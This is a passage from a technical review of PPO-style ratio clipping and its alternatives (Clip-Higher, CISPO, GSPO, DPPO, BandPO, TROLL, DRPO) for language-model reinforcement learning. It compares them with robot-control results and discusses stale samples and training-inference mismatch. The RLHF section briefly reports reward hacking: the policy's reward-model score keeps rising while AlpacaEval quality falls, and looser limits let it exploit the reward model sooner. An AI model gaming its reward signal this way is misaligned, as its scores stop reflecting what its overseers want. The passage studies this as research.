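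Han and Sung (2019) measured a similar pattern in *Dimension-Wise Importance Sampling Weight Clipping for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. In the last pass over each batch, PPO clipped 15 to 20 per cent of samples on Hopper and HalfCheetah and more than 60 per cent on Humanoid. The Humanoid figure is close to the calculated 63 per cent partly by luck, because real updates don't shift every motor equally. If they did, PPO would have clipped a much larger share of samples on HalfCheetah than on Hopper.

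Han and Sung clipped each motor's ratio separately and added a penalty to keep the overall ratio near 1. With this change, almost no Humanoid samples lost their whole gradient. PPO for language models already does something similar by clipping each token's ratio instead of the ratio for the whole response.

The last column of the table, however, shows a difference between robots and language models. On Humanoid, more samples leave the range because the policy as a whole has moved further. As long as the spread stays fixed, the share of samples outside the range and the total variation distance both depend only on d, so a given total variation distance puts the same share of samples outside the range however many motors the robot has.

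A language model has no such fixed relationship between total variation distance and the share of samples outside the clip range. For a bell curve, a distance of 0.19 puts about 68 per cent of samples outside. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and the others rise in proportion, the distance is also 0.19, but only 1 per cent of samples are outside, because the other 99 per cent are the original favourite. This comparison supports Qi and colleagues' argument better than their own two-token example does. It shows that the clip fraction can be a rough measure of how far a robot's policy has moved, but is a much poorer measure for a language model.

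In robot control, too, the ratio can fail to limit how much the policy changes if the spread changes. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved that, for Gaussian policies and policies with at least three discrete actions, the KL divergence between the old and new policies can be arbitrarily large even when the sampled action's ratio is inside the clip range. For example, an update to a Gaussian policy can make the spread very narrow and move the mean so that the density at the sampled action stays the same.

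Suppose a model samples a token with probability 0.5, and the update leaves that probability unchanged but shifts nearly all the remaining probability from one unsampled token to another. The sampled token's ratio is 1, even though almost half the total probability has moved. This can't happen with only two discrete actions, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

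The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often updates come near it. It also shows that the problem can arise with as few as three actions, so it doesn't require a large vocabulary. The simplest version of the test proposed by Qi and colleagues has the same limitation, because it is based only on the token that the model wrote. They also tried a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens.

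### Atari players and rare actions

An Atari player has at most 18 actions. If all 18 start equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.056, and a clip range of 0.2 lets one rise by 20%, or about 0.011, in the first batch before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. At 20% growth per batch, an action needs about 12 batches to reach 0.5, or 23 with the range of 0.1 that Schulman and colleagues used at the start of their Atari runs. The limit is the same for every action at first, so it slows learning without favouring any of them.

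Once some actions have become more likely than others, clipping can favour the wrong ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in a second paper, *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, using a gambling machine with three arms that pay 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so it picks the second-best arm most often. In a simplified model of PPO with ε = 0.2, each batch contains one pull, and the probability of that arm rises by 20 per cent if it paid a positive amount and falls by 20 per cent otherwise. The probabilities of the other two arms change by equal amounts to keep the total at 1.

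- In 60 per cent of cases, the policy pulls the second-best arm, which rises to 0.72, and the best arm loses 0.06.
- In 20 per cent, it pulls the best arm, which gains 0.04.
- In 20 per cent, it pulls the worst arm, which loses 0.04, and half of that goes to the best arm.

On average, the probability of choosing the best arm falls from 0.2 to 0.176, because the policy samples it less often than the second-best arm and each update raises its probability by less. When Wang and colleagues ran PPO itself from random starting policies, it got stuck on a worse option in about 30 per cent of trials with three arms and 20 per cent in a continuous version. Plain policy gradient found the best option, so they attribute the failures to the fixed clip range.

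The trap would usually be less dangerous than the example suggests, because the example scores each arm by its raw payout, while PPO normally uses advantages. Once the policy had nearly stopped pulling the −50 arm, the average payout would lie between 0.5 and 1, so the second-best arm would have a negative advantage and PPO would start lowering its probability. The example also uses only ten random seeds per method.

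The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is a range that widens as the action's old probability p falls. They fix a limit δ on the KL divergence and solve

(1 − p) · log( (1 − p) / (1 − p·r) ) − p · log r = δ

for the lowest and highest ratio r that a policy could reach within that limit. With δ = 0.001, which they used on Atari, an action at one in 18 may rise by about 20 per cent, but an action at one in a thousand may roughly triple. The range never becomes narrower than PPO's own.

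This method earned higher average rewards than PPO on five of six MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each. Widening the range to 0.6 for every action failed on most of those tasks, so the benefit seems to come from treating unlikely actions differently rather than from looser limits in general. The method also did better on the Atari games tested, but there Wang and colleagues removed a bonus for varied choices from their method and kept it in PPO, so the clip range was not the only difference.

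They note that an agent with discrete actions can avoid a bad starting policy by giving all its actions equal probability. A language model can't, because it starts with strong preferences from its earlier training. Those preferences are usually good, but where they are wrong, the better token starts with a low probability.

### How many tokens are really in play

The main objection to the argument is that a trained model rarely gives most of its vocabulary any significant probability, as Ahmadian and colleagues noted about Llama-7B. Figures from Qi and colleagues support this. In one of their RLHF runs, the top 20 tokens held, on average, 99.4 per cent of the probability at the start and 99.9 per cent after 100 training steps.

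They give these figures to justify tracking only 20 tokens when estimating the total variation distance, but the figures also weaken their case against the ratio test. A model that puts 99.4 per cent of its probability on 20 tokens has about as many realistic choices as an Atari player. The tens of thousands of other tokens can't contribute much to the distance between two policies unless an update makes some of them far more likely.

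One reply is that rare tokens add up over a long response. If 0.6 per cent of tokens come from outside the top 20, a 24-token continuation like those in OpenAI's first RLHF experiments has about a one-in-seven chance of containing at least one. A response of 16,384 tokens, the longest that Qi and colleagues allowed in their larger mathematics runs, would contain about 98, or about 16 once the share had fallen to 0.1 per cent. These estimates are rough because the shares come from RLHF, and a model may spread its probability differently on mathematics problems. They suggest that the problem, if real, should be worse in long reasoning tasks than in the short responses of early RLHF.

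The other reply is that rare tokens matter more for learning than their share suggests. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, the clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15. Many came where the model was unsure what to write next, and a different choice at those points is most likely to change the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues add that the upper limit makes a policy less varied because it restricts how much probability unlikely tokens can gain, while likely tokens can still approach a probability of 1. They cite earlier work in which a policy with equal limits on both sides became less random even when its rewards were random.

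Qi and colleagues also list the 50 tokens that ratio clipping removed most often at step 50 of a run with Qwen3-4B-Base. For responses with positive advantages, the list includes "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Let", along with digits and mathematical symbols. For responses with negative advantages, it includes "However", "Thus" and "So". Qi and colleagues infer that clipping interferes with words essential to reasoning.

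The lists are weak evidence for this because they count how often clipping removed each token but not how often the model wrote it. Both include "the" and the digit 1, which are common in mathematical solutions. "Since" might be listed because clipping removes an unusually large share of its uses, or only because the model uses it often.

The figure of 0.15 suggests that both sides overstate the importance of vocabulary size. At most 20 tokens can each have a probability of 0.05 or more, so any clipped token between 0.05 and 0.15 was among the top 20. An Atari player choosing evenly among 18 actions gives each one a probability in the same range, about 0.056. The more important factor seems to be that PPO limits the change in an action's probability in proportion to its old probability, which can cause trouble whenever a good action is unlikely. A large vocabulary would make this worse by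 adding many tokens with probabilities of 0.001 or below, but Qi and colleagues don't say how many of the clipped tokens were that unlikely.

A few measurements could settle most of this:

- **How often the two tests disagree.** A training run could record the old and new probabilities of every sampled token and compute the full total variation distance at a random subset of positions. This would show what share of clipped tokens come from positions where the policy has barely moved, and how often a large move goes unnoticed.
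- **Whether the long tail matters.** Researchers could restrict the model to its 20 likeliest tokens during both generation and training, which would give it about as many choices as an Atari player. If ratio clipping still slowed learning by as much, the size of the vocabulary could not be the cause.
- **Whether rare tokens are special.** Lifting the limit for unlikely tokens also lets more samples contribute to each update. A fair comparison would lift it for an equal number of clipped tokens chosen without regard to probability, then compare scores on new problems.
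- **Whether clipping targets reasoning words.** The clip fraction for "Since" or "However" would have to be higher than for other words with the same old probability.

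## What happens when the clip range is changed in language models

Zheng and colleagues saw little difference between clip ranges in their RLHF runs, probably because few ratios moved far enough from 1 to reach the limits. Clipping happens more often in recent experiments that train models to solve mathematics problems, usually with several gradient steps per batch. The robot studies compared symmetric clip ranges, with values such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while these newer experiments mostly loosen one side, remove the limit for some tokens, or replace the ratio test. Most of the results come from the people proposing the change.

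### A higher upper limit

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO for reasoning tasks, keeps the lower ratio limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28, a change usually called Clip-Higher. As in the argument about large vocabularies, the higher limit lets unlikely tokens increase more in probability, which should keep the policy from losing its entropy so soon.

Raising the upper clip limit gives a token's probability slightly more room to grow in each batch. A token at 0.08 may rise to 0.102 in one batch instead of 0.096. If a token's probability rises to the limit on every batch, it goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 in 19 batches instead of 26.

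DAPO's overall performance doesn't show what the higher limit contributes, because DAPO makes several other changes. It drops the reference-model KL penalty, averages the loss over tokens instead of over responses, and draws extra samples when all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong (Lian, 2025, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*).

Li and colleagues changed only the limit. They trained each of four models twice on mathematics problems with GRPO, once with the usual symmetric clipping and once with DAPO's limits, taking four gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They sampled 32 answers to each problem in three American competitions: AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the estimated chance of at least one correct answer in 32, both averaged over the three competitions.

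| Model | Correct answers, symmetric | Correct answers, DAPO limits | At least one correct, symmetric | At least one correct, DAPO limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

The higher limit raised accuracy by between 2 and 3 points on three models and lowered it by slightly less than 1 point on the 7B model. These are modest differences on small tests. Each AIME has 30 problems, so a model that went from never solving a given problem to always solving it would gain 1.1 points on this average. Li and colleagues ran every experiment three times, but their table has no measure of spread.

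On the 1.5B model, the main benefit may have been stability. Li and colleagues trained it several times with symmetric clipping, and the runs consistently collapsed around step 340.

They also tracked entropy and clipping on the 3B model, and here the evidence fits DAPO's explanation well. With symmetric clipping, tokens with probability below 0.2 that hit the upper limit accounted for about 60 per cent of all clipping in the first 50 steps, while entropy was collapsing, and the policy ended with an entropy of about 0.02. With DAPO's limits, the overall clip fraction was roughly half as large and entropy stayed much higher.

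Higher entropy isn't always better. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle using PPO with an entropy bonus. The bonus raised the clip fraction and the KL divergence, as expected from a policy that explores more, but accuracy was consistently lower than without the bonus over the 520 training steps. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Clip-Higher delayed the loss of entropy, but training often collapsed after performance levelled off.

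Lian's study is independent of the teams behind all three algorithms. It varied the learning rate, group size, KL penalty and extra sampling, but not the clip range. Lian suggests that the effect of Clip-Higher may depend on the case and needs more investigation. In the study, DAPO's extra sampling added over 25 per cent to the time per step, and the best results came from turning it off, so a recipe's success doesn't show that every part of it helps.

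Qi and colleagues varied the upper limit on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, while keeping the lower one at 0.8. The training curves differed noticeably between values. This contrasts with Zheng and colleagues' null result and suggests that the range matters once the policy moves enough to reach it. Qi and colleagues included the sweep to show that their own method is less sensitive to the range, so their results call for the same caution as Mustafaoglu and colleagues' robot results.

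### Lifting the limit for unlikely tokens

If clipping slows learning by holding back unlikely tokens, removing the limit for only those tokens should speed learning up. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's mathematics problems. Their baseline was GRPO with the policy ratio clipped at 0.8 and 1.28. In the other runs, they set the clip range to infinity for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below a threshold α, and kept the baseline range for the rest.

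With α at 0.1, the training reward rose substantially faster than in the baseline. The tokens that the rule still clipped had higher probabilities as α increased, as the design guarantees. The faster learning is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the tokens' rarity was the cause. Qi and colleagues did not compare the rule with lifting the limit for an equal number of clipped tokens chosen regardless of probability.

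They then kept α at 0.1 and lifted one limit at a time. Lifting only the upper limit kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Lifting only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed. Lifting both made learning fast and stable.

This only partly supports DAPO's explanation that the upper limit holds back exploration. Entropy did stay high without the upper limit, but learning was faster because the lower limit no longer stopped the policy from making an unlikely token in a bad response even less likely. Qi and colleagues suggest calling this "Clip-Lower" and connect it to earlier findings on how negative examples speed up training.

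Removing the lower limit reduces entropy because the policy can then quickly eliminate unlikely tokens, and most of their probability moves to tokens that are already likely. This raises the reward until the policy has too few alternatives left to improve. Removing the upper limit increases entropy because the policy can then shift more probability to unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that clipping at the lower limit tends to increase entropy and clipping at the upper limit tends to reduce it. Removing both limits would let the two effects offset each other.

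The results don't contradict the gains that Li and colleagues measured for DAPO's limits either. The baseline in the relaxation test already had an upper limit of 1.28, so the test didn't measure the effect of raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It shows that raising the limit above 1.28 for unlikely tokens did little for learning speed. The test also used only one small model, and Qi and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated it.

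### Capping the weight but keeping the gradient

CISPO, a method from the developers of the MiniMax-M1 model, never removes a token's gradient. It treats the ratio as a fixed weight on the gradient and caps that weight:

min(r, C) · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Qi and colleagues set C to 5 when they compared CISPO with their own method in large runs. With this setting, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 keeps a weight of 1.5, whereas PPO would drop the token. At a ratio of 8, the weight is capped at 5, and the update still raises the token's probability. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the token's probability at any ratio, although the weight shrinks as the ratio falls.

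CISPO keeps training on the unlikely tokens that PPO would clip, but it does not limit how far their probabilities can move. V-trace, one of the two worst policy losses in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments, works the same way with a lower cap on the ratio. Ratios above 5 should be rare at the learning rates used for language models, so CISPO with a cap of 5 is close to having no clip at all.

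CISPO had mixed results in the comparison by Qi and colleagues. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it suddenly collapsed and never recovered. On Qwen3-8B-Base, its score declined late in training, mainly on AIME 2025. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, its performance fluctuated. Qi and colleagues have a competing method, and their runs provide weaker evidence about CISPO in the training setup it was designed for.

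### One ratio for a whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the response, so the algorithm clips or keeps a response as a whole. A clip range of 0.2 therefore has a different effect in GSPO than in PPO, which applies it to each token's ratio.

If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.1 per cent more likely, each token's ratio is 1.001, far inside the usual clip range. The ratio for the whole response is about 2.7, far outside that range, if it is defined as the product of the token ratios, but only 1.001 if it is defined as their geometric mean.

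Averaging also cancels much of the variation between tokens. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of their geometric mean has a standard deviation of only 0.0016, so a clip range of 0.2 would never take effect. The logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 1.6, so about nine in ten responses would fall outside that range. The range therefore has to be far smaller than 0.2 to have any effect on an averaged ratio, and far larger to keep most products inside it.

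The robot studies had a milder version of this problem, but with only 3 to 17 motors, a single clip range still worked reasonably well everywhere. A language model's response has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its length varies between samples.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) found in *TROLL* that GSPO with clipping failed on both models they tried. Qwen3-8B ended up solving none of the problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 9 per cent of a held-out set, compared with about 32 per cent for the other clipped methods. GSPO trained normally when they replaced the clip with their own constraint. A clip range too wide for an averaged ratio could cause the same failure by leaving training without an effective limit, so these results don't show that a ratio for the whole response is unworkable.

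### Limits that depend on a token's probability

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces PPO's ratio test with one that also uses D, a measure of the distance between the old and new policies. A token loses its gradient only if D exceeds a threshold δ and the token's ratio has moved in the direction that the advantage favours. Like PPO, DPPO therefore never blocks an update that would move the ratio back toward 1.

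Computing D over the entire vocabulary would take too much memory. The binary version therefore divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else. If the token's probability went from p to q, the total variation distance between these two-way distributions is

D_TV = |p − q|

and the KL divergence is

D_KL = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p) / (1 − q) )

Neither estimate can exceed the true distance over the full vocabulary, so the test may miss a large change but cannot overestimate one. A top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately, the most the generation software could report. In a run on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it did no better than the binary version.

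Li and colleagues' method, BandPO, starts from the full distribution and computes how far one token's probability can move before the policy exceeds a given KL limit. The way to raise one token's probability with the least KL divergence is to scale all the others down in proportion, which leaves one unknown. The equation to solve is then D_KL = δ, with D_KL given by the same formula as above. Wang, He and colleagues used the same equation in 2019 to widen PPO's range for unlikely actions.

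DPPO's binary KL version and BandPO set the same limits on each token because both use δ = 0.05 in their main KL experiments. In effect, two teams have tested the same rule on different models. The table shows how far a single batch can move a token's probability before each rule removes the incentive to move it further.

| Old probability | Ratio 0.8–1.2 | Ratio 0.8–1.28 | Change of at most 0.2 (DPPO, total variation) | KL of at most 0.05 (DPPO and BandPO) |
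|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008–0.00012 | 0.00008–0.00013 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.064–0.096 | 0.064–0.102 | 0–0.28 | 0.02–0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.40–0.64 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.35–0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.64–0.96 | 0.64–1 | 0.60–1 | 0.66–0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.79–1 | 0.79–1 | 0.79–1 | 0.92–1 |

The total variation version with δ = 0.2 is looser than ratio clipping almost everywhere. It allows any token with probability below 0.2 to fall to zero, which makes it close to the relaxation test with both limits lifted. It is hardly ever stricter on likely tokens, so if it outperforms clipping, the reason can't be that PPO's limits on those tokens are too loose. The KL version does tighten the limits on tokens with probability 0.8 or above.

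Li and colleagues tested whether that tightening helps by relaxing BandPO's limits for likely tokens to match DAPO's, while keeping the wide limits for unlikely ones. The figures are again percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three competitions.

| Model | DAPO limits | BandPO, relaxed for likely tokens | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
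| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 |

BandPO scored highest on every model. Relaxing it lowered the score each time, by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but most of these differences are about the size of one AIME problem. On the two smaller models, the relaxed version did no better than DAPO's limits, so the wide limits on unlikely tokens seem to have contributed little there by themselves.

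The size of the KL limit made a similar difference. On the 3B model, δ = 0.05 scored 22.0 per cent, while 0.03 and 0.10 both scored about 20.4, slightly below the score with DAPO's limits. On the 7B model, all three values scored higher than DAPO's limits. So a limit that adapts to the token's probability still needs tuning, and a poor choice of δ can remove the gain on a small model.

BandPO clipped about as many tokens as symmetric clipping did, but almost never because an unlikely token's probability had risen too far. Entropy under BandPO settled at about 0.2, similar to DAPO's and ten times that under symmetric clipping. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokens to clip matters more than the number.

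### DPPO in larger runs

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO in five larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Three runs used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Of these, one was a plain run, one trained with the same sub-networks that were chosen during generation, and one used LoRA. One of the other two runs used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already learned to reason at length, and the other used the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO's ratio limits were 0.8 and 1.27. Training took four gradient steps per batch on the 8B model and eight on the others.

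Both binary versions of DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 in all five runs. GRPO collapsed on the model that could already reason. GRPO's entropy also became too high in every run, whereas a higher upper clip limit is meant to keep entropy from falling too low.

This pattern is easier to explain by the balance between the upper and lower limits than by how strict they are overall. The total variation version of DPPO is looser than GRPO's limits for almost every token, yet training with it was more stable. GRPO's limits gave token probabilities more room to rise than to fall, which favours high entropy, while DPPO's limits allow the same change in both directions.

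The results are learning curves from DPPO's developers, who don't report how many times they repeated each run. The five configurations agree, so a lucky seed probably doesn't explain all of the results, but four of the five share nearly the same 30-billion-parameter architecture. In smaller tests on a model derived from Llama and on puzzles such as Sudoku, where only the limiting rule differed, DPPO did better than clipping in most settings. Its advantage was more often faster learning than a higher final score. Varying δ from 0.10 to 0.20 for total variation, and from 0.05 to 0.15 for KL, made little difference on the 30B base model.

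Two RLHF experiments compare DPPO with GRPO in a setting closer to the one Zheng and colleagues designed PPO-max for. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 against a reward model, and DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO with both models. Qi and colleagues then evaluated a Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length |
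|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

DPPO's lead over GRPO was 7.7 points in raw win rate but 3.9 after adjusting for length, so its longer responses may account for some of the difference. The table comes from step 150 because AlpacaEval scores fell after that, even as the reward continued to rise. Between steps 150 and 450, DPPO's reward went from 51.3 to 70.3, while GRPO's went from 36.7 to 45.2. A looser limit lets the policy both learn from the reward model and exploit it sooner. Exploitation is less of a danger in mathematics, where a program checks the answer.

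### Projecting the whole distribution

Ratio clipping and DPPO both discard the gradient of a token that has gone too far. Becker and colleagues keep it. Their method, TROLL, computes the new distribution over tokens at each position and checks its KL divergence from the old one. If the divergence is above a bound, TROLL replaces the new distribution with the nearest one that satisfies it. The replacement is a blend of the old and new log-probabilities:

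log π = ( η · log π_old + log π_new ) / (η + 1) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the algorithm searches for the η that brings the divergence down to the bound. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the network now gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With η = 1, the blend is about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. TROLL computes the policy ratio from the blended distribution and passes gradients back through the calculation. An added penalty pulls the network's own output toward the blend, because otherwise the network could keep drifting while the blend stayed within the bound.

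TROLL makes this calculation practical by storing only the sampled token and up to 64 of the most likely tokens. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, but 5 to 10 tokens usually held 99.999 per cent of the probability. This is further evidence that a trained model has few realistic choices at a typical position. Unlike DPPO's binary test, the calculation detects probability moving between tokens that the model did not sample.

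Becker and colleagues trained two models on DAPO's mathematics problems with five algorithms. They ran each algorithm with its original clipping and again with TROLL instead, using the verl library's default settings where they could. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved.

| Model and limit | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | PPO | GSPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, clipping | 64.0 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0.0 | 62.6 |
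| Qwen3-8B, TROLL | 69.1 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, clipping | 32.3 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 9.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TROLL | 38.9 | 38.9 | 35.3 | 39.0 | 38.0 |

TROLL did better than clipping in every column. Its gains varied more on a broader collection of mathematics tests. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, TROLL improved the score by only 1.0 point, and with Dr. GRPO, clipping was ahead by 0.3 points. With PPO, which has a critic, TROLL gained 8.3 points. On programming problems, TROLL improved GRPO's success rate by 7 to 18 points across different sizes of Qwen3.

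TROLL adjusted about the same share of tokens as clipping removed, so its better results didn't come simply from restraining more of them. Its KL bound affected training, as the width of the clip range does. A tighter bound slowed learning without lowering the final result, while a looser one led to worse scores. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread between runs, but the consistency across algorithms is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

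TROLL changes both the measure of distance and what happens to a token beyond the limit, so its success doesn't show that the ratio itself was the problem. A later method separates these changes better.

### A gradual penalty, or no limit

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, keep DPPO's measure of distance but replace its sudden cut-off. Four of them had also worked on DPPO, so theirs is a follow-up and not an independent replication. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by a weight. For a token moving in the direction that its advantage favours, the weight is

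1 − |p − q| / δ

where p and q are its old and new probabilities. The push weakens as the probability changes, stops at δ and reverses beyond it. When a token has moved the wrong way, the minus sign becomes a plus and the correction gets stronger.

Çağatan and colleagues' CFPO uses the same idea with the policy ratio in place of the probability. Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), one of the methods in the new comparison, uses the same formula as CFPO. A ratio-based weight can become very large after a tiny change in an unlikely token's probability. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8 per cent of tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less.

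Yao and colleagues compared five rules in six settings: no limit, GRPO with DAPO's limits, SPO, DPPO and DRPO. The models ranged from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, and two of the settings used reduced numerical precision. DRPO matched or beat the best of the other rules in all six settings. GRPO and SPO were often unstable, especially at reduced precision. DPPO was stable on the 30B base model but often learned more slowly than DRPO. A version of DRPO that applied its penalty only beyond DPPO's limit performed about as well as full DRPO. This suggests that most of DRPO's gain over DPPO comes from pulling back tokens that have passed the limit.

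These results are harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues report a threshold of 12.5 for both SPO and DRPO. A probability can't change by more than 1, so if 12.5 is the δ in the formula, DRPO's weight would stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and never reverse, which is almost the same as having no limit. The number may instead be a coefficient, in which case δ could be 0.08. For SPO, a threshold of 12.5 would allow ratios of up to 13.5 before the push reversed, compared with 1.2 in CFPO's reasoning experiments. That difference could explain why the same formula was stable in one study and not in the other.

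The version with no limit did surprisingly well in some settings, matching the stronger methods where clipping or another poorly chosen limit lowered the score. But its performance dropped during training in three of the six settings. On Qwen3-4B-Base, its accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 25 to 17 per cent. Ahmadian and colleagues' view that a language model can train without clipping therefore holds in some of these settings, but we can't predict which ones from the final score alone.

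## How stale the samples are

Ahmadian and colleagues removed the clip without hurting performance, probably because clipping had affected less than 5 per cent of the loss. Qi and colleagues saw training collapse when nothing limited the updates. The age of the samples might explain the difference, because the choice of limit should matter more the further the current policy is from the one that generated the samples.

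### Three sources of the gap

PPO creates part of the gap by taking several gradient steps on each batch. In robot control this is usually the only source.

Delay adds to the gap. Long responses take a long time to generate, so many systems generate responses on one group of machines while training on another. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that some coding tasks finish in minutes and others take hours or days. The policy may have changed many times before training first uses a response, and different parts of one response can come from different versions of the model.

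Training–inference mismatch remains even when samples are neither reused nor delayed. Most teams generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. The programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. Running the generator with 8-bit numbers to save time widens the difference. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different sub-networks.

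Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the mismatch from the rest of the gap:

log(p_now / q) = log(p_now / p_then) + log(p_then / q)

Here q is the probability that the generation software recorded for the sampled token. The training software computes that token's probability as p_then with the weights that generated it and as p_now with the current weights. The first term on the right measures how far the policy has moved, and the second measures the mismatch between the generation and training software.

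Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on the Countdown number puzzle for 40 steps. With an 8-bit generator, the mismatch stayed at about 0.02 per token. When the generator instead kept its original weights for the whole run, the movement term grew about a hundredfold.

The generator and the training software can agree closely on average but differ widely on a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference in log-probability for Qwen3-1.7B, but the largest differences were close to 1, which means one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes responses in which the generator gave a single token a probability above 0.4 and the training software gave it about 0.01, while the other tokens differed by only about 0.001.

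Mismatch also affects unlikely tokens more. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the programs' disagreement about a token's log-odds, ε, has a similar spread for likely and unlikely tokens. If the training software gives the token probability p, its ratio to the generator's probability is

p + (1 − p) · e^ε

With ε = 0.3, the ratio is 1.003 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.31 for a token with probability 0.1. The second ratio is outside the usual clip range before training has changed the policy.

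### When clipping takes effect

The ratio also depends on which probability the training code uses in the denominator. The code can use the probability that the generator recorded, or recompute it in the training software with either the weights that generated the sample or the weights at the start of the current batch. Researchers call the policy in the denominator the anchor.

Suppose a token has a positive advantage and each update raises its probability by 3 per cent. The table shows its ratio under each anchor, with an upper clip limit of 1.2.

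| Situation | Anchor: recorded by the generator | Anchor: recomputed with the generator's weights | Anchor: recomputed at the start of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample, first update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fresh sample, fourth update | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Fresh sample, eighth update | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Sample ten updates old, first update | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Fresh sample, first update, but the generator gave it 0.40 and the training software gives it 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

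With two or four updates per batch, fresh samples and no mismatch, this token's ratio never comes near the limit, so changing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.3 has no effect. At the eighth update, clipping removes the token's gradient whichever anchor is used. Delay and mismatch can trigger clipping on the first update, but only if the anchor leaves them in the ratio.

A clip fraction of zero does not prove that the samples are fresh. *Probe the Harness* (2026) reports 21 runs in which the generator lagged behind training. Each batch received one update, and the code recomputed the anchor just before that update, so the clip fraction was always exactly zero. But when the generator went 96 updates without new weights, its KL divergence from the current policy reached 7 to 9 per token. A divergence of 7 means that, on geometric average, the generator gave each token it sampled about 1,100 times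 the probability that the current policy did.

### Qi and colleagues' stability tests

Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset that the model could already solve before training. A stable method should eventually solve nearly all of them, so failure is easy to recognize. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 problems, and they took four gradient steps per batch. They used BF16, a 16-bit number format with coarse rounding, to expose numerical issues.

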